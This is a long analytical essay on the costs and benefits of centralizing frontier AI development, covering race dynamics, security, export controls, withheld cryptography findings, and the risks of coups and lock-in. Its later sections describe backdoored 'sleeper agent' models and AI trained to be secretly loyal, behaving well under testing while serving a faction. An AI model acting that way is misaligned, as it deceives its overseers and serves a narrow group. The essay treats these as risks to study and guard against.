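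Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and hold back their models. This objection affects the size of the risk in the urn argument more than the argument's logic. Four careful projects with a 1% risk each would still carry a total risk of 3.9% if they were independent. But merging them would reduce that risk by less than three percentage points, which makes the drawbacks of centralization harder to justify.

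### What one company can do alone

One might hope that a responsible leader in a race could simply slow down. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had done so. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident had forced the decision, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

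*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic delayed one stage of training while the rest of its research continued. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the effect, but even an effect several times larger would be under two weeks.

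Anthropic's other experiment, which may achieve more, is to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help develop the next one. The AI Futures Project expects that keeping this up while AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants legislation requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran a 60-day wait through the AI Futures Project's model and found that it delayed superintelligence by about four months. The delay is limited because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

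These figures should not count too heavily in favour of a merger. A single national laboratory that postponed one training run and kept its researchers busy would probably gain only a few days too. Slowing progress was also not the delay's only purpose, and six weeks of security and alignment work may be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive on nearly the same date. Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished a pre-training run and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

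Rivals make the problem worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A disaster at any of them ruins all three, but each gains from being first, so each takes more risk than the group would choose. If one laboratory slows to the pace best for all three, the other two slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

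### Slowing rivals without merging them

In Gan's results, three laboratories that race take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. When a common rule binds all three, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4%. This reduction doesn't require a merger, so most of the safety benefit that people expect from a single project could in principle come from regulation, or from an agreement among the laboratories if antitrust law allows it.

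Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and presents them as illustrations. The gain also depends on the model's generous assumption that a year of ordinary safety research removes almost two-thirds of the danger at every later stage. If safety research is less productive than that, slowing down is worth less, whether a regulator or a single project causes the delay.

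The type of rule also matters. In the model, making every laboratory devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, five times the usual share, lowers the risk only to about 54%, because the laboratories would still race. Gan similarly concludes that the White House accord will not slow development, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

In Gan's model, adding laboratories makes each one race harder, so the number of developers still matters when nobody regulates them. But a regulator that can enforce a limit on speed removes most of that effect. In their Forethought paper, Hadshar and Davidson similarly give the prospect of regulating American companies as one reason for tentatively concluding against a merger.

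Competition can also reward safety. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that rivals have reason to scrutinize each other's systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and has built Anthropic's strategy on it. He tells new employees who joined because of some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies soon become much more interested in the practice.

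In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, precautions only slow a team down. Suppose instead that precautions also attract customers and recruits, who help the team regain half the ground it loses in the race. With five teams that know neither their own capability nor one another's, full enmity and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60%, the same improvement as halving the number of teams. A single project would not have this incentive to take precautions, because it would have no competitors and its staff could not do frontier work elsewhere.

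The evidence that real companies race to the top is thin. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and the White House accord soon recommended similar steps to the whole industry. Others may be following a good practice here, but the recommendation came through the government, so market pressure may have had little to do with it. Amodei also gives an account of recruiting, but he heads a company that benefits from that account. Customers can reward only the safety they can see, and the worst dangers may appear inside a laboratory long before any customer uses the model.

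A race to the top on safety can also speed up the race to build more capable AI. Amodei admits that a company does more to raise other companies' standards when it is in the lead, and that leading accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. He thinks the safety gains don't justify the acceleration, because even Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. If he is right, competition might raise safety standards every year and still leave them too low.

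A merger might not end racing among the Americans either. Hadshar and Davidson point out that teams inside one project could race each other, for instance to have their design chosen for the next large training run. They would probably race less fiercely than companies do, because a team that loses still belongs to the project that succeeds. In the same five-team example, if the merged project kept three competing teams but halved their enmity, the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 33%. With no internal rivals, it would fall to zero.

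### Racing with China

An American merger would leave Chinese developers in the race. Suppose China had only one serious project and the United States had five. Merging the American projects would reduce the number of teams from six to two. In the model with public capabilities, full enmity and *μ* = 1, that lowers the chance of disaster from 86% to 67%. In this example, most of the benefit of centralization comes from removing the last rival, which a national project cannot do.

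The better argument for a national project is that it would have a larger lead. In the public setting the winner's safety is *Δ*/*e*, so doubling the lead doubles the precautions the leader can take without losing. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A nine-month lead would let American developers pause for up to nine months at the most dangerous stage and still finish first. If pooling American chips brought AGI six months closer, the lead would grow to 15 months. Hadshar and Davidson note that, paradoxically, speeding up now could reduce racing later.

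China could cancel the gain by pooling its own chips. If it also gained six months, the lead would return to nine months. The merger would then have made matters worse, because the race would be as close as before but both countries would reach dangerous capabilities six months sooner, with less safety research done.

A hostile reaction could do harm even if China did not narrow the lead. Suppose the lead *Δ* is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.6. If the merger convinced each side that the other meant to dominate it, and enmity rose to 1, safety would fall to 0.3 and the chance of disaster would rise from 40% to 70%. Hadshar and Davidson mention a blockade of Taiwan as one way China might try to slow an American project.

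The United States might also fail to gain or use a larger lead. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to be more bureaucratic, and perhaps less inventive, than several companies, which would offset some of the benefit of pooled chips. They add that a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, even if it had time to do so.

Research on how laggards behave is mixed. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states racing to deploy a risky technology, finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the state that is behind holds back until it catches up. This supports the case for a large lead, although China is very capable and a merger could make relations more hostile. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds that people playing a two-player race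 develop less safely when they fall behind. If the laggard's system can also cause a disaster, as in the urn argument, a larger American lead might make the leader safer but China more dangerous.

Regulating American companies might slow China without provoking it in this way. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that Chinese developers learn partly from American systems, by training on the outputs of American models or by stealing algorithms and weights. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to copy. Six months of American restraint would therefore shorten the American lead by less than six months, though nobody has measured how much less.

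How much the lead matters depends on how long safety work will take. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If so, a lead of 15 months instead of nine would be valuable. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, and so will probably require an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious about negotiating. On his view, a national merger would be useful mainly if it made a deal easier to reach, and a merger designed to beat China would probably make one harder to reach.

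## Whether central control keeps dangerous AI from spreading

A developer can win the race carefully and still lose control of its model if someone copies it. Limiting proliferation is therefore the other main benefit that supporters expect from centralization. Merging the American laboratories would leave thieves fewer targets and could end American releases of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A merger would do much less to stop developers in other countries from building their own models, partly by training them on the answers of better ones (distillation).

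### What a thief could attack

An "attack surface" is all the points where an intruder might get in. Hadshar and Davidson observe in their Forethought paper that part of it grows with the number of projects, because each has its own security systems and perhaps its own models to protect. The rest grows with total size, since a spy can try to recruit any employee or enter any building. Merging five laboratories removes four security systems but not necessarily any people or buildings. If the merged project grew much larger than the five combined, it could be easier to penetrate.

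A single project would be harder to steal from, because it would have more money than any one firm and the best security the state can offer. But it would also be a more tempting target, so attackers might try harder and strike before its defences were ready. If five firms were developing AI instead, a thief who broke into the weakest might get a model months behind the best.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralization would probably do more to stop proliferation in general than to stop China. Better security shuts out weaker thieves, whereas China has the resources and the motive to try harder. An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a criminal group has a 4% chance of robbing any given firm and a rival state has a 20% chance. State-level security would cut these to 1% and 10%. A single project would be as safe from criminals as one well-secured firm, but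 the rival state would concentrate on it and succeed 40% of the time. If the attempts on different firms are independent, the chances that each attacker gets at least one model are:

| Arrangement | Criminal group | Rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Five firms, commercial security | 18% | 67% |
| Five firms, state-level security | 5% | 41% |
| Single project | 1% | 40% |

Nearly all the improvement here comes from the security rather than the merger. A government could provide that security to several firms or require them to have it. Hadshar and Davidson think that companies would meet even very high standards because AGI would be worth so much to them, and that research might make strong security cheaper. The comparison depends on how hard the state attacks the single project. If the state's chance of success were 50% instead of 40%, merging the secured firms would make theft by a state more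 likely.

### How long a lead could last

Perfect security would preserve a monopoly only until somebody else reached the same capability. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that money alone cannot keep a developer far ahead. They compare a leader, whose spending on training grows 3.57-fold every year, with a "meek" developer that spends a constant $1,000 on a model. Each year, both get 1.4 times as much computation per dollar from better chips, and better algorithms make each computation 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year, and the leader's about 14-fold.

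The model measures performance by loss, which is lower the better an AI predicts text. Loss depends on compute *C*, counted in arithmetic operations:

*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can push loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above that floor, so the leader soon has little room to improve, while the meek developer keeps improving. With these numbers, the gap in loss between them starts at zero, peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, and falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year, the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the meek developer. Under an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, the gap would peak after about ten years.

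Gundlach and colleagues call the period when large developers are far ahead a "governance window". Regulators can then aim their rules at a few organizations, and trusted developers can study powerful models and work out safety procedures before everyone has access to such models. They also suggest that a safe organization could lengthen the window by investing very heavily, which is an argument for a single well-funded project. But they warn that small groups can accumulate power during the same period.

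A rule that covers only the largest training runs would become less effective as algorithms improved. The paper cites regulatory thresholds of 10²⁶ operations in the United States and 10²⁵ in the European Union. If algorithms keep improving 2.8-fold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take fewer than 5 × 10²⁴ in three years, below both thresholds. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that governments would have to monitor far more systems, or regulate something else, such as data, algorithms or research breakthroughs.

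However, the delay before smaller developers catch up can grow even as the gap in loss shrinks. On the paper's growth rates, the $1,000 developer reaches the leader's year-five capabilities nearly five years after the leader does, and the delay is longer for later capabilities. The delay is what matters for a dangerous capability, so it could be more useful to regulators than the shrinking gap suggests.

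The result is also least reliable where the danger is greatest. Gundlach and colleagues say that a tiny difference in loss can hide a large difference in ability, and that a competitor with fast-growing compute might keep pulling ahead in an adversarial contest. Hacking is such a contest. The researchers are also unsure whether their model applies to AI that learns by trial and error or from data it generates itself, rather than from human text. In the model, everyone has the same algorithms. A laboratory that kept its methods secret, or used its own AI to improve them, could hold a lead that the model rules out.

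The cost of running a finished model falls much faster than the cost of training one. The paper assumes that a user with a fixed budget can run a model nine times larger each year, until even the largest is affordable. Anyone who steals a model or downloads open weights pays only to run the model.

### The measured gap

Open-weight models are months behind the leading "closed" models, whose makers keep the weights private. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found an average gap in general capability of three months in October 2025. Since January 2026 the average has been four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI institute had estimated four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching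 up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The true gaps may be larger, because *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into seven or eight.

These figures don't test the prediction of *Meek Models*, which concerns developers with fixed budgets, but the paper's growth rates help explain them. At those rates, a follower that always had a quarter of the leader's effective compute would stay about six months behind. Well-funded followers can therefore limit how long the leader is the only developer with a particular capability, even if they never catch up.

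A secretive single project might stay ahead longer than these figures imply, because they compare released models and a laboratory may hold a better one in reserve. Followers also learn from the leaders through distillation. A single project could prevent this by selling no access, but that would leave everyone else with worse AI. Separate companies can also make distillation harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic helped delay the next flagship model from Chinese developer Z.AI.

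### Restriction or resilience

If restriction usually delays the spread of dangerous AI by months, its value depends on what defenders do in that time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should rely mainly on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They think limits on who may have powerful AI are hard to enforce, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of each capability keeps falling. They also argue that such limits can leave society less able to defend itself. If everyone depends on a few models, one flaw affects them all, and if a restricted capability leaks, defenders will have had little practice against it. They would put most defences outside the model, such as in email filters and in software that its owners have already patched.

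This argument is strong where defenders can use the same AI as attackers and each failure does limited damage. For example, filters for fraudulent emails can improve as the emails do. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons. A single release could start a pandemic, while a vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute, so giving both sides better tools could still favour the attacker. Governments reasoned similarly when they confined the remaining smallpox stocks to two laboratories. Gundlach and colleagues expect many people to benefit from cheap AI, but they name bioweapon design as a danger of wide access.

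Software falls between these cases. AI that finds flaws helps the people who repair them, but a repair doesn't protect users until they install it. Epoch AI reported in October that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. Restricting the best American models would not have prevented this. Faster updates would have helped, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

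Temporary restriction can still help if defenders get access first. In September, for example, OpenAI decided to release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A few days earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies had warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) mentions hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. A lead of six or seven months may be enough to repair a widely used program, but probably not to replace the old equipment in every water plant.

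### The withheld cryptography findings

In late 2026, AI companies had to restrict a discovery as well as a model. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's new "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

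Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publication gave criminals little to exploit. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already moving to new algorithms and could gain confidence in the ones that withstood attack.

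The later findings alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the agency wanted to confine any further research to a small team that coordinated closely with it.

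It is unclear how far the companies complied. They announced no pause in their joint statement, and Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed the accounts on December 8.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, objects to any slowdown of such research in her paper *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supports care over when and how to disclose a dangerous result, but argues that nobody can count on keeping mathematical discoveries inside one country or a handful of laboratories, and that cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attacks. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

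The companies' experience supports her. If two laboratories separately found such weaknesses within months, others could too, even if those two stop looking. A pause does leave less to steal than secrecy does. A mathematical attack might fit in a few pages, and a thief who copied them could use the attack without the model that found it.

Cryptography is also an unusually good case for withholding details, because a replacement already exists. A bank can adopt the post-quantum standards without knowing exactly how the old ones fail, so a public warning gives it most of what it needs. The NSA issued such a warning on December 2, and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. If no replacement existed, defenders would have to study the attack to build one, so a pause would delay them too.

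VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, and that the arrangement resembles "a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei approves of it as proactive. If the report is right, the government already had something close to a veto over several competing firms without a merger. Outsiders cannot judge how well it used that veto, and the NSA, which breaks codes, may have its own reasons to keep a weakness secret.

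### Renting chips abroad

The US chip rule of November 2026 is meant to slow the spread of AI by limiting who can build it. Export controls already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, says the rule should prevent this.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule that, since November 19, has required exporters to get a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre supplying "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres already serving such customers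 have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

The rule could reduce the number of foreign developers able to keep up, though it does not reduce the number of American ones. The Business Times reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Its newest model would then be about three months older on average, even if each release came as close to the frontier as before. Z.AI's delayed flagship might not be released until 2027 or later.

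Developers can partly make up for having fewer chips with better designs. In the same week, Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If that is true, it supports the warning in *Meek Models* that limits on compute may not keep frontier capabilities from spreading.

The rule also removed an export control on model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had introduced the control for certain advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced within months that it would not enforce the framework. The control would have limited where companies could send their weights, but it would have done little to stop a hacker. Chinese developers who can no longer rent enough chips will have more reason to steal a finished model, so the chip rule makes security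 at American laboratories more important.

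## How a single project could entrench control

Security that protects a model from theft also keeps out people who might check how its owners use it. The exclusive control that supporters of a single project want for safety is also what a small group would need to take and hold power. For that to happen, the project would have to avoid outside scrutiny, keep its best systems to itself, form close ties with the state, and use AI for work that rulers once needed willing people to do.

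### Losing outside scrutiny

Hadshar and Davidson point out in their Forethought paper on a single Western project that competing laboratories have the expertise to recognize malpractice at a rival and an incentive to expose it. If the laboratories merged, journalists and academics could still criticize the project, but few could tell whether it had trained a model to favour its own leaders.

If any competent laboratory that examined such a model had a 30% chance of noticing the bias, there would be a 76% chance that at least one of four rivals working independently would notice it. A merged project would rely on its own staff, who would have only a 30% chance of noticing it and could be ordered by their superiors to keep quiet. These invented figures overstate the benefit of competition, though, because companies can question one another's released models but cannot inspect the weights,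 and they never see a model that a rival uses only internally.

A single project would have no rival to take its customers, so it could also sell the public an old model and keep a much better one for its own staff. This would cause economic loss and weaken everyone who might need to resist the project. Courts, legislators, newspapers and opposition parties would have worse advice and worse computer security than the people they were trying to restrain.

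A single project would probably also work more closely with the government. Hadshar and Davidson reason that officials have limited attention and there is only one president, so the fewer projects there are, the closer each one's relationship with the government will be. The project would gain resources that no AI company has, such as intelligence reports and legal powers. The government would become less independent of the project it was supposed to supervise.

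### Taking power with few followers

Anyone who seizes a country needs help from people who can refuse. Soldiers must be willing to follow illegal orders, and officials must be willing to keep working for the new ruler. Plotters also have to recruit without anyone reporting them. If each recruit has a 5% chance of giving the plot away, a conspiracy of twenty stays secret only 36% of the time, but a conspiracy of three does so 86% of the time.

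In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. The most direct way is to replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. A head of state could staff the army and civil service with AI systems that obey no one else. This might look like ordinary modernization until the head of state gave an illegal order.

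The leaders of an AI project could also train its systems to be secretly loyal to one person or group, and few employees would need to know. Such a system would behave well in every test and act for that person or group only when it had the chance. If the project used the system to help build the next one, the system could pass on its loyalty. In time, the project might sell secretly loyal systems to the army.

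Simple versions of such hidden behaviour already exist. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A lasting loyalty to a person is harder to instil than a response to a date, because the AI would have to work out what that person wanted in new situations.

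People plotting to take power may not need a model that is secretly loyal to them if they have exclusive access to a powerful model that obeys its users. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about models with superhuman ability in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. A few senior people could set thousands of copies of such a model to work on increasing their power while everyone else used weaker models.

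Having several developers makes secret loyalties easier to discover and exclusive access harder to keep. It also lets an army buy from several suppliers, so that no one company's leaders control all its systems. But it does little to stop a president from replacing soldiers with obedient AI, since the president needs only one company willing to supply it. Protection against that has to come from law and from whoever controls military purchasing.

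People could also lose control of their government without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and economies serve people partly because they depend on human work. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. If AI did most of the work, citizens would still vote but would have less to bargain with. In an interview with the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue and the candidate offering the most generous handouts wins, while a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes.

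Such a change would be large, because power is still fairly dispersed. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1% (Hadshar, 2025, *Extreme power concentration*). But gradual disempowerment does not depend on a single project. If five companies automated the same jobs, citizens would lose the same bargaining power with the state. A merger would matter mainly because one organization would then control the AI labour that replaced human workers.

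### When a developer becomes a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, January 2026) describes how the first project to build AGI might come to govern the world without setting out to. The project must first decide whose instructions its AGI will follow. The obvious choice is its own governing board, which would then control the AGI and every system the AGI helped to build. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate almost the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. Nobody could then force the board to give power back, though it could still choose to.

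Whether a single project could entrench control depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how much of it the project can manage alone. If a rival is six months behind and capabilities double once a year, the leader is only 1.4 times ahead, but if they double every month, it is 64 times ahead. If monthly doubling stops after three months, the lead peaks at eight times and the rival catches up six months later. If progress requires new chip factories or foreign equipment, the suppliers can refuse to help. MacAskill and Hadshar think nobody yet knows any of these things about an intelligence explosion.

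"Counting the Costs of Safety Measures That Centralize AI Development" considers a private company the least likely developer to become a world government. The company's own government starts with far more force, can watch what it does, and can take it over if it becomes too strong. A national project has no such authority above it, but other countries could still demand a copy of the model by threatening war or withholding parts that chipmakers need. A coalition of governments might escape even that pressure, because it could include the whole supply chain and would leave fewer powerful adversaries outside.

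"Counting the Costs of Safety Measures That Centralize AI Development" tentatively argues that the prospect of a world government makes a coalition of democracies more attractive than private companies, despite evidence that might seem to favor companies. A company's AGI would by default answer to its chief executive or to its board and shareholders, and nobody designed corporate boards to govern the world. The chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. The paper also predicts that governments would hastily seize a company that came close to such power, without involving their allies. It presents these as weakly held views about one scenario, not as an overall case for a government project.

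The note uses a simple model to explain their preference for several governments. If each country's leader has a 20% chance of trying to turn the project into an autocracy, and four leaders would have to agree, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This is much too optimistic, because democratic leaders respond to some of the same crises and political movements, so their failures would not be independent. If there were even a 2% chance that one crisis turned all four toward autocracy, the risk would be more than twelve times the model's figure. The calculation also assumes that each government has a real veto, which MacAskill's own proposal would not give America's partners on ordinary decisions.

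MacAskill and Hadshar would leave authoritarian countries out of the coalition, but offer them large benefits and assurances about their sovereignty. In a survey they cite, 64% of people across 24 countries approved of military or strongman government, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. They also argue that moving from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens multiplies the diversity of moral views by 100 million, while including all 8 billion people adds much less. This is a reasonable argument against autocracy but a less convincing reason to exclude most of humanity, since people in the excluded countries may hold views that no member country represents.

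### Why the control might last

Most tyrannies end, so a central project could make its control permanent only by changing whatever usually ends them. The economist Bryan Caplan examines this in *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008). In extracts on Econlib (2005), he notes that Hitler's regime lost a war within thirteen years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China moved toward a market economy after Mao's death. Caplan asks whether these regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck.

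Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime survives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it. But as long as freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and those leaders may lose their faith as a result. Caplan therefore fears any technology that solves this problem of succession, and any political movement toward world government, which would remove the freer countries.

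On this view, an American project would be less dangerous while China and others remained competitive, and more dangerous if its lead grew so large that it no longer had to learn from anyone. An international monopoly would end outside competition by design. More governments would have to fail before a tyrant could take over such a project, but fewer countries would remain outside it to overthrow the tyrant.

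Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could solve the succession problem, in which rulers age and their successors reinterpret the founder's wishes. Computers can copy digital information exactly, so an institution could store a detailed record of its founders' values in many places and correct any copy that changed. It could also preserve an AI that understood those values and ask it how they applied to new situations. Other AI systems could watch for drift and restore an earlier copy if they found any. If AI also did the policing, the regime would not need later officials to believe in it.

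They conclude that technology would allow such an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it could defend itself against outside attack. They do not forecast that this will happen. The conclusion also assumes that people can reliably give an AI the goals they choose. Success at alignment would therefore make a permanent human dictatorship easier to build, even though it would make AI takeover much less likely.

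The means of lasting control might also arrive close together. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* puts the chance of an intelligence explosion beginning within ten years at more than one in three, and predicts that several new ways of preserving power would soon follow. One example is the first allocation of star systems, which would shape later ownership even if the owners later traded them. A reader asked whether the trajectory would still be fixed if several long-lived institutions had conflicting values. It might not be if Caplan is right about outside competition.

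The economist Robin Hanson doubts that such control would be permanent. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argues that even a power that dominated Earth would have to compete with expanding alien civilizations in about a billion years. That is a fair objection to the claim that control could last forever, but it would do little for people living under the regime before then.

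A more immediate reason for doubt is how many things a regime would have to get right. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains that it would first have to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government. It would then have to eliminate outside competition and internal resistance, and prevent political and social change. Surveillance, autonomous weapons and AI could make each of these easier, but failure at any one might bring the regime down.

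Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand, as he recounted on Econlib (2008). Spread evenly, that is about 0.05% per decade. 80,000 Hours considers the true risk well below his figure. Neither estimate is much help in judging a particular AI project, because most of the danger might fall in the few years when one developer could pull far ahead.

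### The case for a central power

A fair comparison also has to count the entrenched control that competition could produce. If an intelligence explosion is large enough, one of several companies may win the whole contest, and its chief executive may face weaker checks than a public project would. The chances of entrenched control might then look like this, with invented numbers:

| Arrangement | If one developer gains a decisive lead | If none does |
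|---|---|---|
| Several companies | 25% | 1% |
| Single public project | 15% | 5% |

With these figures, the single project carries less risk of entrenched control only if the chance of a decisive lead is above about 29%. Pooling chips and removing rivals would probably make such a lead more likely, which would raise the threshold. This dependence on the chance of a decisive lead helps to reconcile Hadshar's two papers. Hadshar and Davidson expect that governments could keep any company from getting so far ahead, so they tentatively oppose a merger. Hadshar and MacAskill consider what to prefer if a decisive lead happens anyway.

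Several powerful actors might also fight. Nuclear deterrence has so far worked among a small number of states. If many governments and groups had superintelligent AI and cheap weapons, one of them might miscalculate or not care about retaliation. This is a serious argument for limiting who has such AI, but only a weak one for merging American developers. OpenAI and Google do not have armies, so merging them would not reduce the number of states able to go to war. A merger might even make war more likely. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that excluded countries could respond to the prospect of a world government by stealing the project's model weights, neglecting safety or attacking the project.

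The best argument for central power is that some weapons favour the attacker. One feared example is mirror life, bacteria made from mirror-image versions of normal biological molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognize. Defenders would have to counter every such weapon because an attacker would need only one that worked. Controlling the ingredients could mean inspecting every laboratory on Earth, which might be more intrusive than controlling the AI. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once many people have copies, so even someone optimistic about defence might want to restrict it until the defences were in place.

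If that reasoning is right, someone needs the power to find and stop forbidden AI projects, but that enforcer does not have to be the only developer. A regulator could license several companies and still shut down an illegal data centre, provided the state could overpower anyone who resisted. This arrangement would become harder to sustain if a licensed company's AI grew strong enough to defy the state, or if falling training costs let thousands of people build dangerous systems. The state might then want the best AI for itself, and it would have many of the powers a dictator needs.

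Some people want a central power to keep the future open. Hanson reads MacAskill as hoping for enough central authority to pause change and limit competition between values, because the most aggressive culture might otherwise win and entrench itself. An authority able to do that could also make its own values permanent, especially if it kept its power afterwards.

Caplan warns that exaggerated fears of doomsday could be used to justify a world government and so bring about the greater catastrophe. His lesson from the twentieth century is that "moderation and inaction are underrated". In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, Somin adds that people harmed by a world government could not leave for another country. These are good reasons to demand strong evidence before creating a world government, but they do not show that the dangers of AI are exaggerated. Inaction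 is a poor policy if a single release of a weapon could kill billions of people.

### Dictatorship, extinction and AI takeover

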